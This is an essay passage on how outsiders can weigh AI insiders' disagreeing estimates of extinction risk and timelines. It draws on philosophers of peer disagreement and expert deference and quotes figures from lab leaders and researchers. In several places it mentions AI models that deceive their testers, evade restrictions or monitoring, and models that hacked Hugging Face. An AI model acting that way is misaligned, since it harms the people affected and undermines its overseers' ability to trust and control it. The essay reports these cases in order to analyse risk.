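An outsider who sees only the two estimates can't make much use of Kelly's view, because she does not know which insider read the logs correctly. She will probably end up between 10% and 40% whether Kelly or Elga is right. But their dispute affects what she can infer if the insiders continue to disagree. If Elga is right, two insiders who regard each other as equals and have compared notes should end up with similar estimates, much as Aumann's theorem requires of ideal reasoners with the same prior probabilities. Lasting disagreement then means that one of them is stubborn or does not really regard the other as an equal. If Kelly is right, one of them may be holding firm for a good reason.

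Many insiders are not equals in the relevant sense. Elga counts two people as equals if they are equally likely to be mistaken about the question. Other philosophers use the word more narrowly, for people who also have the same evidence. A pretraining researcher who knows how fast models are improving and a safety researcher who knows how often models deceive their testers have different evidence, so it would be surprising if they gave the same estimate, even if neither had made a mistake.

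Elga also denies that his view requires people to suspend judgment about everything their clever friends dispute. In a messy controversy, people also disagree about many connected questions, so each has reason to think the other is a poorer judge of the whole subject. Hubinger and a sceptical colleague probably disagree about how soon AI will automate its own development and about what today's test results show. Each may then rate the other's judgment below their own and keep their view. An outsider cannot use this reasoning to favour either of them, because she has no opinions on the connected questions by which to judge them.

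Outsiders also benefit when insiders don't follow the equal weight view too closely in public. If everyone at a lab moved to the average before speaking, outsiders would hear one figure and couldn't see the spread of estimates or the separate reasoning behind them. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that experts should form their own judgments from the evidence, even though the rest of us have to rely on others. A lab could let insiders learn from each other and still preserve their independent judgments by recording each person's estimate before and after a discussion.

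### Letting an authority replace one's own reasons

The case for full deference comes mainly from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who adapted it from Joseph Raz's work on political authority. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) explains that Zagzebski thinks an authority's belief should replace one's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. A driver who accepts the authority of the law may know she is late, but she stops at a red light without weighing that against the law. Zagzebski considers such deference justified if a person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working the question out herself.

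Raz's argument for this is essentially arithmetical. Suppose an authority is right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a layperson on 600, with independent errors. They will disagree on 420 questions, and the authority will be right on 360 of those. A layperson who always follows the authority gets 900 right. If she instead sides with herself in a quarter of the disagreements, chosen at random, she gets 825.

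Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and the subject has to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People keep second-guessing this rule, though they cannot improve on it. They choose green about 75% of the time and are right only 62.5% of the time.

But Raz assumes that the layperson has no other relevant information. Suppose she overrules the authority on only 20 of the 1,000 questions, where she has seen decisive public evidence, and is right on 15 of them. She then gets 910 right, more than the authority does. So full deference gives the best results only where the layperson cannot tell when the authority is likely to be wrong. An outsider who hears an insider discuss unpublished test results is usually in that position. She is better placed to judge when the insider talks about public opinion, legislation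 or the behaviour of foreign governments.

Lackey gives two objections to the theory itself. One is that the theory makes the beliefs of cults and white supremacists rational. People who grew up in such a group may conscientiously judge that they do best by believing its teachings, because the group shaped the judgment they use to assess those teachings. A milder version of this could affect someone who reads about AI only among doomsayers, or only among people who laugh at them.

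Her other objection is that a person who has let an authority replace her reasons has no grounds left for rejecting an outrageous claim. Suppose a churchgoer regards her pastor as an authority on morals, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. On Zagzebski's view, his word replaces all her evidence to the contrary. A defender can answer that the claim is itself a reason to stop treating him as an authority. *Preemptive Authority* illustrates this intuition with an expert who forecasts a rain of millstones. The answer is reasonable, but it means the layperson must keep using some of her own judgment.

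Disagreement creates a further difficulty for full deference. A reader cannot let both Coxon's and Hubinger's word replace her own reasons about whether Anthropic acts responsibly, because Coxon would have her believe that it does not and Hubinger that it is trying its best. A follower of Zagzebski could tell her to defer to the more reliable of the two, but Lackey thinks this looks hopeless when each has a whole framework of connected beliefs and the reader has no independent way to compare them. The follower could also tell her to treat the research community as the authority, but then she has nothing to defer to until the community agrees.

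Lackey herself proposes treating experts as advisors, whose testimony is evidence to weigh with everything else. This amounts to partial deference. When two advisors conflict, the reader becomes less certain, but she keeps all her other evidence and can still use whatever both advisors accept. The drawback, which Raz identified, is that a biased or ill-informed person will sometimes weigh expert advice badly.

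Elga describes an option in between, which is to treat an advisor as a "guru" by believing what she would believe if she also had your extra evidence. Coxon, for instance, has not seen Anthropic's internal safeguards since he resigned. If the company later publishes a new one, a reader who treats him as a guru should ask what he would conclude after learning of it, rather than repeat his old verdict. Elga says his view extends to advisors who are better or worse judges than oneself, so a reader could also give Hubinger most of the weight and a columnist a little.

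### Waiting for a consensus

Laypeople need not choose between individual experts if they can recognise a consensus. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that anyone with a high school education and web access can recognise one. She ranks expertise on a scale from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers and leaders in the field. She lists signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest and selective use of data, and of irresponsibility, such as repeating a claim without answering its published refutation. To check for a consensus, the layperson then looks for surveys of the literature, surveys of experts and joint statements by leading scientists.

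Anderson tests the method on climate change, starting from a web search and Wikipedia. She cites a survey of research papers in which 75% explicitly or implicitly accepted that people are warming the climate, 25% took no position and none rejected it. She writes that laypeople do best to suspend judgment until such a consensus exists.

Anderson's tests fit published science much better than they fit the AI labs. She counts it against an expert to go to the press before making the case to other experts, to withhold data for no good reason, or to take money from those with a stake in the answer. Coxon and Hubinger gave their warnings in public posts. Insiders often cannot share the data behind their opinions, though confidentiality may be a good reason, and nearly all are paid by companies with a stake. Her method would therefore favour academics who publish in journals but may never have seen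 an unreleased model. That may still be the right result on many questions. But outsiders want to hear from insiders mainly because of what the labs do not publish, and her method gives them no way to assess that.

Suspending judgment is also harder for a government than for a private reader. If expert estimates of the risk run from 0.1% to 50%, an official who suspends judgment still has to license a model or refuse. Treating the risk as zero until the experts agree would in effect side with the most optimistic of them. Here, Anderson's advice can reasonably mean that officials should not adopt any one estimate and should look for decisions that remain sound across most of the range.

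In *When the Experts Are Uncertain* (2013), the political theorist Melissa Lane places herself between Scott Brewer, who doubts that ordinary citizens can evaluate experts, and Anderson, who thinks they can. She argues that both wrongly confine laypeople to judging the experts, when citizens also have to judge some of the experts' claims. She applies this view to the Italian town of L'Aquila.

In March 2009, after months of small tremors, a commission of scientists and officials met in L'Aquila, Italy, and one official told the public that the tremors were a favourable sign because they discharged energy. Six days later, an earthquake killed more than 300 people. A court convicted the commission's members of manslaughter in 2012, and an appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014. Neither the residents nor the scientists could forecast an earthquake. But a resident could have asked whether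 seismologists accepted that small tremors make a large one less likely, and whether "no sign of danger" meant the same as "safe".

Laypeople can ask AI insiders similar questions, such as whether an estimate specifies a harm and a date, which steps lead from a model that deceived its testers to everyone's death, and what result would change the insider's mind. An insider who cannot answer may still be right, but laypeople then have less reason to rely on the estimate.

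### How dissent can support a majority

Dellsén argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that when experts disagree about some questions in their field, this is a reason to trust them on the questions where they agree. Climate sceptics have argued, by contrast, that scientists who cannot agree whether warming recently paused should not be trusted about warming at all.

He compares two explanations of a consensus. Experts may have agreed because each examined the evidence critically and the evidence was strong, or they may have followed a leader or the crowd. Agreement alone does not show which explanation is right. But people who follow the crowd would probably do so on neighbouring questions too, so open disagreement there counts against the second explanation.

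The argument also works in Bayesian terms if experts are more likely to disagree on related questions when their consensus is justified than when it is not. Suppose a reader is 60% confident that a consensus rests on good evidence. She thinks experts would disagree on related questions 80% of the time if it does and 40% of the time if it does not. Seeing such disagreement should raise her confidence to 75%.

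Dellsén also considers the objection that disagreement shows experts to be irrational. He replies that disagreement shows at most that some of them are, and often not even that, because they may have different evidence or background beliefs. The consensus still has good support if the rational experts also accept it.

Dellsén's argument applies only where nearly all the experts agree, so it cannot support any particular p(doom). It does support narrower claims, such as that the risk from today's models is low. Hubinger says this, and the people from the labs who laughed at warnings about AI risk presumably do not think the risk is higher. They agree on this but disagree about what comes next, so they are probably not just copying one another. The shared claim is limited, since models can do harm without threatening extinction, as OpenAI's did when they hacked Hugging Face.

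Some dissent from a claim can also strengthen the case for accepting it. Dellsén, in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, asks whether a layperson should be more confident in a theory that every expert accepts or in one that a few reject. In his example there are 100 experts, each with a 90% chance of judging the theory correctly, and the layperson knows that at least 51 accept it. She thinks there is a 1% chance of groupthink, meaning that virtually all the others copied the majority. Of the levels of agreement he considers, 95 out of 100 supports the theory most, and complete agreement supports it only about as well as 86 out of 100.

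If 49 independent experts are each right 90% of the time, all of them will be right only about 0.6% of the time, and they will split 44 to 5 about 18% of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that groupthink makes all 100 experts in a group agree 30% of the time and exactly 95 of them agree only 1% of the time. Someone who began 50% confident in the theory should then be about 74% confident if all 100 agree and more than 99.9% confident if exactly 95 do.

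The French physicists who followed René Blondlot in reporting "N-rays", a form of radiation that does not exist, illustrate Dellsén's point. But his result concerns cases where a few experts dissent from a large majority. AI insiders, whose estimates of the probability of extinction range from 0.1% to 50%, are far from that situation, and their disagreement does not make any one estimate more credible.

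### Why expert disagreement does not make outsiders equals

Disagreement among insiders does not show that outsiders know as much as insiders do, though critics sometimes conclude this. The range of insiders' views does not measure how accurate outsiders are. Outsiders disagree as well, so if disagreement proved ignorance, it would prove that outsiders are ignorant too.

The inference also fails because experts who haven't settled a question may still know something about it. Goldman distinguishes the main questions of a field from questions about the state of the evidence. Insiders may not know whether superintelligence would kill everyone but still know which tests their lab ran, how often a model evaded its restrictions and which safeguards failed. As Lackey notes, experts who disagree about a main question often agree about the considerations that bear on it. *What Do Experts Know* similarly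 distinguishes an expert's knowledge from her opinion, and examines how disagreement can help a layperson tell them apart. An insider's p(doom) is an opinion in this sense, while her report of a test result may be knowledge.

*Experts in Politics* (Lane 2024) quotes the philosopher David Estlund: "in life-and-death medical decisions, what could be stupider than holding a vote?" A patient whose two surgeons disagree has a reason to consult a third surgeon, but hardly any reason to poll the other people in the waiting room. She still makes the final decision about how much risk to accept for how much benefit. Anderson likewise says that scientists have no special expertise in the value judgments that enter into applied science. This limit on AI insiders' authority would remain even if they all agreed about the size of the danger.

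Disagreement can remove a reason to defer when insiders are evenly split. Suppose insiders are right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, outsiders are right 55% of the time, and everyone's errors are independent. When two insiders disagree, each has a 50% chance of being right. An outsider's own opinion is still right 55% of the time, so she does slightly better to trust herself than to follow one of the two at random. But if the insiders split two to one, the majority is right 70% of the time, and if they split three to one, it is right about 84% of the time.

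Even when insiders split evenly, the example is more favourable to the outsider than real life would be. Her 55% is an average over easy and hard questions, and insiders divide mostly on the hard ones, where she probably does worse. She has also usually formed her opinion by reading what insiders wrote, so her vote isn't independent. And risk estimates don't cancel out the way opposing yes-or-no answers can. If one insider says 1% and another says 25%, the outsider still has a reason to stay somewhere near that range rather than say 0.001% or 90%.

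No single insider deserves full deference on the probability of catastrophe, because others with a comparable claim to authority give incompatible estimates and an outsider has no good way to choose between them. The distribution of estimates can still deserve partial deference, since it shows which values informed people take seriously and how many hold each. A claim that nearly all insiders accept deserves more weight than any of the disputed figures, if they reached it at least partly independently.

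### Agreement, groupthink and what would count in favour

Defenders of deference can fairly complain that critics call disagreement among insiders ignorance but might have called agreement groupthink. Someone who would count either result against insiders has learned nothing from it. Under Bayes' rule, if a wide spread of estimates lowers confidence in insiders, a narrow one must raise it at least a little. A critic can consistently hold that agreement would have raised his confidence very little because the labs share an outlook, but then his distrust comes from that outlook, and the disagreement adds much less than he suggests.

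Defenders can make the same mistake in reverse if they treat agreement among insiders as proof of the danger and disagreement as proof of healthy independent thinking, so that either outcome counts in their favor. Dellsén's argument does not justify this, because it requires near-agreement on one claim and disagreement on others.

Both sides could avoid the problem by saying in advance what pattern would persuade them. For a claim such as "this model can evade its monitoring system in ordinary use", a good pattern would include most of the following:

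- People at several labs, and some outside testers with the same access, wrote down their estimates before they discussed them.
- Most of the estimates lie close together, and a few named dissenters have published their reasons.
- The people who agree about this claim disagree openly about related ones, such as how soon superintelligence will arrive.
- The estimates move closer together when people share their evidence, and less when they merely hear one another's figures.
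- Some of those who agree would have preferred a different answer, for example because it delays a product that they built.

Miriam Solomon's *Scientific consensus needs dissent* likewise urges laypeople to examine how experts reached a consensus. Outsiders can seldom do that for the frontier labs, because the early estimates and the discussions that changed them are usually internal. A lab that wanted outsiders to defer to its staff could publish those estimates, without names if necessary, alongside each model's safety report. Until labs do so, outsiders will have trouble telling whether agreement among insiders is well-founded or merely reflects a wish to get along.

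## Risk estimates and timelines stated by lab leaders and researchers

Because the labs do not publish their staff's estimates of the danger, outsiders rely on what individuals choose to say in posts, interviews and videos. Lab leaders often describe the risk without giving a number. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should rank alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans*, but this does not commit any of them to a probability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that AI would "probably lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime, as quoted by the blogger newellstreet in *On AI Doom*. Taken literally, "probably" means more than 50%, but the joke about companies makes the remark hard to treat as a forecast. By 2023 Altman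 was writing that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world", according to The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*.

Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, has said that the odds of extinction are not zero (Fortune, 2026), a claim nearly everyone in the debate could accept. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development. The letter warns that a good outcome is not guaranteed (Financial Express, 2026), but it does not estimate the probability of a bad one.

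### Figures for catastrophe

Other leaders and researchers have given numbers, some easier to trace than others. Hubinger gave his in a post on X, which Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* quotes. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Irving, a former insider who worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, gave theirs on camera, as reported by The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* and the Czech technology site Smartmania. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his to Axios, which also repeats Elon Musk's and Geoffrey Hinton's. The figure for Yann LeCun, long Meta's chief AI scientist, comes second-hand from JLW Newsletter (2026) and deserves less trust than the rest. Jensen Huang is the most prominent industry leader among those least worried about the risk, as IBTimes UK's *Nvidia CEO Jensen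 Huang Guarantees '0% Chance' AI Will End the World* (2026) reports, though his company, Nvidia, makes AI chips and is not a frontier lab.

| Speaker | Role at the time | Event | Period | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist of the nonprofit Resolution | Human extinction | Not stated | About half | September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% | 2025 |
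| Elon Musk | Head of xAI | Human extinction | Not stated | Up to 20% | Quoted in 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Former Google researcher (left 2023) | Human extinction | Not stated | 10–20% | Quoted in 2026 |
| Evan Hubinger | Alignment science lead at Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% | 9 September 2026 |
| Neel Nanda | Research scientist at Google DeepMind | Human extinction | Not stated | At least 10% | September 2026 |
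| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist at Meta (he has since left) | Human extinction | Not stated | Below 0.01% | Quoted in January 2026 |
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive of Nvidia | AI ends the world | By 2030, in reply to warnings about that date | 0% | September 2026 |

Among people who work or have worked at a frontier lab, only Hubinger specifies both the harm and the period his estimate covers. His figure and Nanda's are minimums, so either man could believe the risk is 11% or 60%. Amodei's 25% may reflect a change of mind or be the top of an older range, since NDTV gives his range as 10–25%.

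Hinton has become more guarded about his estimate of extinction risk. On the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 he called a 10% chance of extinction a reasonable estimate, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*. But he has also said in a BBC interview that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", as quoted by the economist and columnist Harford (2026) in *The problem with P(doom)*.

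LeCun also reportedly said that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe us out. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs strikes roughly once in 100 million years, or about one chance in a million per century. That comparison is a much stronger claim than "below 0.01%", and he probably meant to dismiss the risk, not calculate it.

Several of these figures are at or near 10%, but that may not reflect agreement. Axios explains that inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. If so, several people may have chosen the same round number to mean "I don't know, but it isn't small". *Superintelligenza artificiale*, from the Italian site Punto Informatico, remarks that nobody would get into a lift that crashed one time in ten, yet 10% now almost passes for the moderate position.

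### The frominside.ai interviews

Nanda and Irving gave their figures to Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do and what motivates them. Palisade has recorded 22 interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and by late September 2026 it had published 12 of them on frominside.ai.

Nearly all of them are worried, but their reasons and conclusions differ. Nanda calls his figure "ridiculously high" and says he would leave DeepMind if he did not think his work reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, says that a superintelligence would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, says nobody knows whether AI will cure cancer, take every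 job or kill everyone. He gives no number, and his statement is consistent with almost any estimate not close to 0% or 100%.

Palisade admits in its FAQ that the sample is not representative, Smartmania reports. It found people through its contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to take part, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. The only person from Anthropic is Ladish, who has left the company.

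A hypothetical example shows how much the selection of interviewees could matter. Suppose the labs employ 2,000 researchers, 200 of them on safety teams, and that half of the safety staff and a fifth of everyone else put the probability of extinction at 10% or higher. That is 23% of all the researchers. Suppose also that an interviewer talks to twelve researchers, nine of them from safety teams, and that people with estimates this high are three times as likely as others to accept an invitation. About eight of the twelve, or 67%, would then put the probability at 10% or higher, compared with 23% across the labs.

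Some pressures work the other way. The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, says that such interviews lean towards former staff because lab culture discourages current staff from speaking, and some, especially at Anthropic, lack permission, so worried employees may be missing too. He takes this as evidence that the warnings are not marketing, since a company that wanted to advertise the danger would let its staff talk. That seems a fair point about staff, but it applies less to what executives say to investors. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind leaves the judgment to viewers and says that people should distrust her because the lab pays her.

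The interviews are good evidence that some current or former employees of each of the three companies are seriously alarmed. They can't show how common this alarm is, and Palisade doesn't claim they can.

### The calm insiders and their reasons

Mesazhi also relays the reasons that sceptics from the labs gave the BBC. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the new fear was exaggerated because it came without details or evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there is no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

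Fraser's point is sound but does not contradict Hubinger, who never claimed that such an outcome was inevitable. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction at a little over 10%, which means he thinks it probably won't happen.

Rishub Jain spent seven years at DeepMind and founded Sampura Research, an AI safety research company, in 2026. He told the BBC that people laughed partly because the idea that AI would kill everyone was old, and AI staff had not suddenly come to it the week before. He thinks experts' views are much more nuanced than the public quarrel, and that there are concrete risks to prevent, such as users or hackers getting round a model's safety restrictions. His complaint seems to be about the tone of the warnings and the sudden attention to them, rather than about whether AI is dangerous.

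According to TVW, LeCun has argued that the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown and that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will control what information people see. On this view, a rule that only a few trusted labs may train powerful models would make the main danger worse, while on Hubinger's view it might help.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls the extinction predictions exaggerated and irresponsible. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that would have to slow down if the warnings led to limits, so his interest in reassuring people is at least as clear as the labs' supposed interest in alarming them.

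The New York Times, in an article carried by The Straits Times, found a very different mood in the same companies than the BBC did. It drew on about a dozen employees, many of whom wanted more caution. One Anthropic employee wrote about Coxon's posts in a company chat, "It's what we've all been saying." The BBC's sources had laughed, but these employees were meeting over private dinners to organise. Neither outlet surveyed opinion across a lab, and each probably found a real group of people who talk mostly to one another.

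### Timelines and what they measure

Insiders' timelines differ as well, though they often concern different milestones.

| Speaker | Role at the time | Milestone | When | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI | The "AGI era" | Already here | September 2026 |
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive of Nvidia | AGI | Already here | September 2026 |
| Tao Lin | Safeguards researcher at Anthropic | Superhuman AI | By the end of 2027 | November 2026 |
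| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist of Resolution | "Full-blown superintelligence" | Two to three years, but possibly 10–20 | June 2026 |
| Elon Musk | Head of xAI | Money no longer matters | 2036 | 2026 |

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and labs define it differently. OpenAI defines it as systems that can outperform humans at most economically useful tasks. A 2023 paper from Google DeepMind put less weight on economic value and more on surpassing humans at useful work or learning new skills from little data, according to Financial Express. Brockman welcomed the press to the AGI era at the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and Huang said of the same model that "AGI has arrived", The National reported. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, avoids the threshold, writing that AI need not match every human ability to become very useful or very dangerous and that it "just needs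 to surpass enough of them", as CBS News quotes him. If he is right, which abilities come first matters more than the date of AGI.

Lin's and Musk's forecasts are largely about the economy. Lin expects almost every human could become permanently unemployable and live on welfare, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns* (2026). Musk told The Economist that goods will become so cheap that governments will hand out a universal high income. Ibrahim, who has an inside view of DeepMind's work, doubts such predictions.

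Irving's forecast is about what AI will be able to do, and he gives a reason why the economic effects could come years later. He told Reed (2026) on the 80,000 Hours Podcast that people have barely begun to learn how to use existing models. He thinks that if all training of new models stopped for ten years, people would still be getting more out of the old ones. An insider could therefore expect superintelligence in 2029 without expecting most people to have lost their jobs by then.

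Current models are much better at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as writing code that passes a test, than at "fuzzy" tasks that need judgment, intuition or long-term planning. Irving's uncertainty about the date comes mainly from whether this gap will persist. If it does, superintelligence could take 10–20 years, which he says he hopes for, but he thinks people put too much weight on this possible bottleneck. His range still runs from two years to 20, so he is much less certain than the short version of his forecast suggests.

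A short timeline does not imply a high risk estimate. Huang thinks AGI is here and sees no chance that it ends the world, while Irving expects superintelligence within a few years and compares humanity's survival to a coin toss. Someone who defers to an insider about dates therefore needs separate reasons to trust that person about danger. Predicted dates are easier to check than risk estimates. Lin's prediction about superhuman AI, for example, can be checked by January 2028 if he has said clearly enough what would count.

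### Matching the event, the period and the conditions

Much of the distance between the figures for catastrophe could come from their wording. A single person could believe all of the following without contradiction:

- a 12% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036;
- a 20% chance that it does so by 2046;
- a 25% chance that things go really badly in some way, extinction included, by 2046;
- a 50% chance that AI has killed everyone by 2100.

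Depending on how the question was worded, this person could give the same answer as any of the six worried people in the first table. So those six may not disagree, even though their figures range from 10% to 50%.

If Irving's risk were the same in every decade and reached 50% by 2100, it would be about 9% per decade, close to Hubinger's minimum of 10%. An even risk is unlikely, though, because Irving expects superintelligence within a few years. He presumably places much of his risk early, which would put his figure for the next decade well above 9%. He may still agree with Hubinger, whose "more than 10%" has no upper limit, but we can't tell because Irving gives no period and Hubinger gives no definite number.

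Some forecasts are also conditional, so two people can accept the same forecast and still disagree about the overall risk. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects "we will permanently lose control of it" and that most people could then die. Suppose a reader takes this to mean an 80% chance of losing control and, if that happens, a 50% chance that most people die. If the reader thinks there is a 25% chance that someone builds superintelligence this way, the risk of most people dying as a result is 10%. If the reader puts that chance at 1%, the risk is 0.4%.

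Hubinger's two posts of 9 September 2026 are the clearest case of a disagreement that turns out to be smaller on closer reading. The first, which included his figure, spread worldwide. In the second, he clarified that his worry was superintelligence, not present models, whose risk Anthropic's latest Risk Report also calls low. He added that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

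Hubinger and Fraser disagree less than the first post and the BBC's quotations suggest on their own. Fraser was talking about the lack of evidence that models will pursue deadly goals, and Hubinger does not claim that today's models are about to do so. They may differ only about what today's models can tell us about much more capable ones, and an insider's access helps least with questions about future systems.

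Differences in wording don't explain all of the disagreement. An event defined more broadly and over a longer period must be at least as likely as any narrower event it includes. If LeCun's "below 0.01%" covers all future time, it includes the next ten years, for which Hubinger's estimate is more than 10%. The two estimates then differ by a factor of at least 1,000. Even if LeCun meant 0.01% per year, or about 0.1% over a decade, they differ by a factor of at least 100.

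Harford reports that AI systems forecasting for the Automatic AI Risks Outlook project put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%. This conflicts with Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all eight billion by 2036, because killing everyone includes killing a billion. The two estimates differ by at least a factor of two, and probably by far more, since most ways of killing a billion people would leave the others alive.

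### A dispute that access has not settled

Irving's long-running disagreement with Amodei illustrates what may underlie the risk estimates. Irving told Reed that they sketched it on blackboards in 2018 or 2019, when both were at OpenAI. Amodei thought that if developers trained a model on plenty of good behaviour and then scaled it up, the good behaviour would carry over. Irving expected an abrupt change when models pass from human level to superintelligence, and he pointed out that none of the available data come from beyond that change.

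His experience at DeepMind made him more doubtful. Around 2022 he worked there on Sparrow, a model trained mainly to answer factual questions, which was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. This behavior didn't carry over to poetry when the team trained the model on that as well. It still answered factual questions decently, but it readily wrote horribly racist poems.

The same story could also support Amodei's side. Sparrow was a weak model by today's standards, the team could see the fault, and developers could correct it with more data. Irving thinks better models may generalise better, but he objects to relying on this so heavily. He also argues that a failed attempt to make a model more capable does little harm, since developers notice and try again, whereas a bad enough alignment failure might be impossible to undo.

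The labs plan to train a good character into their models, use models to help supervise other models, and monitor them closely for bad behaviour. Irving thinks this could work, but he complains that nobody has a strong argument that it will, because all the evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important respects.

Both men have had years of close access to frontier models, and for a time they worked at the same company. Their dispute is therefore better evidence than most that people with similar access do not converge. It also suggests a reason why they don't. If they mainly disagree about what happens above human level, no test so far has covered that, and more tests of the same kind will not force either man to give way.

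Irving also suspects a selection effect, which he compares to evaporative cooling. As people who distrust generalisation leave, those who remain are on average more confident that good behaviour will carry over. If he is right, a lab's staff could become calmer without anyone changing their mind or learning anything new. His own departure is an example, though it does not show whether those who leave or those who stay have better judgment.

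Insiders sometimes change their minds. Christiano long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he wrote of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A warning from someone who used to expect things to go well is stronger evidence than one from a lifelong pessimist, since he has probably seen something that changed his mind. But outsiders can't tell how much his view has changed unless he gives both his earlier and current estimates as numbers.

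### Numbers without a validated method

Many critics think these estimates should carry no weight, whoever states them. The fullest version of this argument is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They ask how a forecaster could persuade a sceptic and find only three known ways.

One way to estimate a risk is by induction from past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of a crash because it has records of many similar drivers, called a reference class. Human extinction by AI has no such class. People have proposed using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

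The second basis for a probability estimate is deduction from a reliable theory. Sherlock Holmes once put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he had worked out that the man was searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Scientists can estimate asteroid risk partly this way because asteroids follow known physical laws. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop and how people will respond.

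The third and only remaining way is subjective probability, a number that expresses how strongly a person believes something. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for their evidence. When they reissued the essay in 2026, they wrote that the latest estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024 and that p(doom) mainly serves to disguise vague intuitions as measurements. They don't accuse forecasters of bad faith, and they support forecasting in general. Narayanan advises a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

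Harford's doubts are more about the purpose of the numbers. He lists small talk, attention and reputation among the common motives for forecasting, and he is not convinced that exchanging p(doom) figures is a good way to begin a serious conversation about regulation. He describes planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Even an accurate total would not have saved them, because they neglected to ask whether the demand would be for mainframes or for laptops and game consoles.

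The usual reply is that a subjective probability at least states a person's uncertainty more clearly than words do. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that many expert forecasters protected themselves with vague language, warning that a crisis "may soon" come without saying what would count as a crisis or by when it would happen. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When their colleague Sherman Kent asked what odds they had in mind, the answers ran from 20% to 80%. Christiano's "meaningful risk" and Ibrahim's "not zero" are vague in the same way. If Hubinger had written only that he was very worried, nobody could have shown that he and the AI forecasters contradict each other.

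A subjective probability can also have practical content. Economists often explain it by the bets a person would accept. Nobody can collect on a bet that the world will end, but a loan works in much the same way. Someone who is sure that everyone will survive the next ten years should ask for $100 back on a ten-year loan of $100, ignoring interest. A borrower who puts extinction at 10% and cares only about the money should be willing to promise up to $111, since she has a one in ten chance of never having to repay. At 50%, she should be willing to promise up to $200. Few people have made such loans, but the example shows that estimates of 10% and 50% are distinct beliefs with different practical consequences.

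The reply defends the numbers as a way to communicate, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept nearly all of it. But stating a guess precisely does not make it accurate, so outsiders should treat an insider's figure as a summary of what that person believes and then ask for the reasons.

This criticism applies to calm insiders as much as to alarmed ones. LeCun has no reference class for extinction by AI either, and claiming that the chance is below one in 10,000 requires a better theory of future AI than claiming that it is around one in ten. Huang's 0% is the hardest figure to defend, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can move a probability of exactly zero. If a model's behaviour turned out to be 100 times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in a safe one, someone at 10% would move to about 92%, someone at 0.01% to about 1%, and someone at 0% would stay at 0%.

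In practice, however, the criticism usually favours those who are less worried about AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state should not restrict people on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants a restriction, for example on the open release of AI models, has to justify it. Discarding all the estimates removes support for the restriction but does not weaken the case for leaving things alone, which needs no estimate.

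That may be the right rule for a free society, but it is a view about who should have to justify themselves, and unreliable forecasts do not establish it. Someone who thinks the people exposed to a danger are owed a justification could start from the same forecasts and demand that the labs show that their systems are safe. Deferring to LeCun because Hubinger's 10% is only a guess would be a mistake under either rule, since LeCun is guessing too.

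## Surveys, interview studies and forecasting exercises

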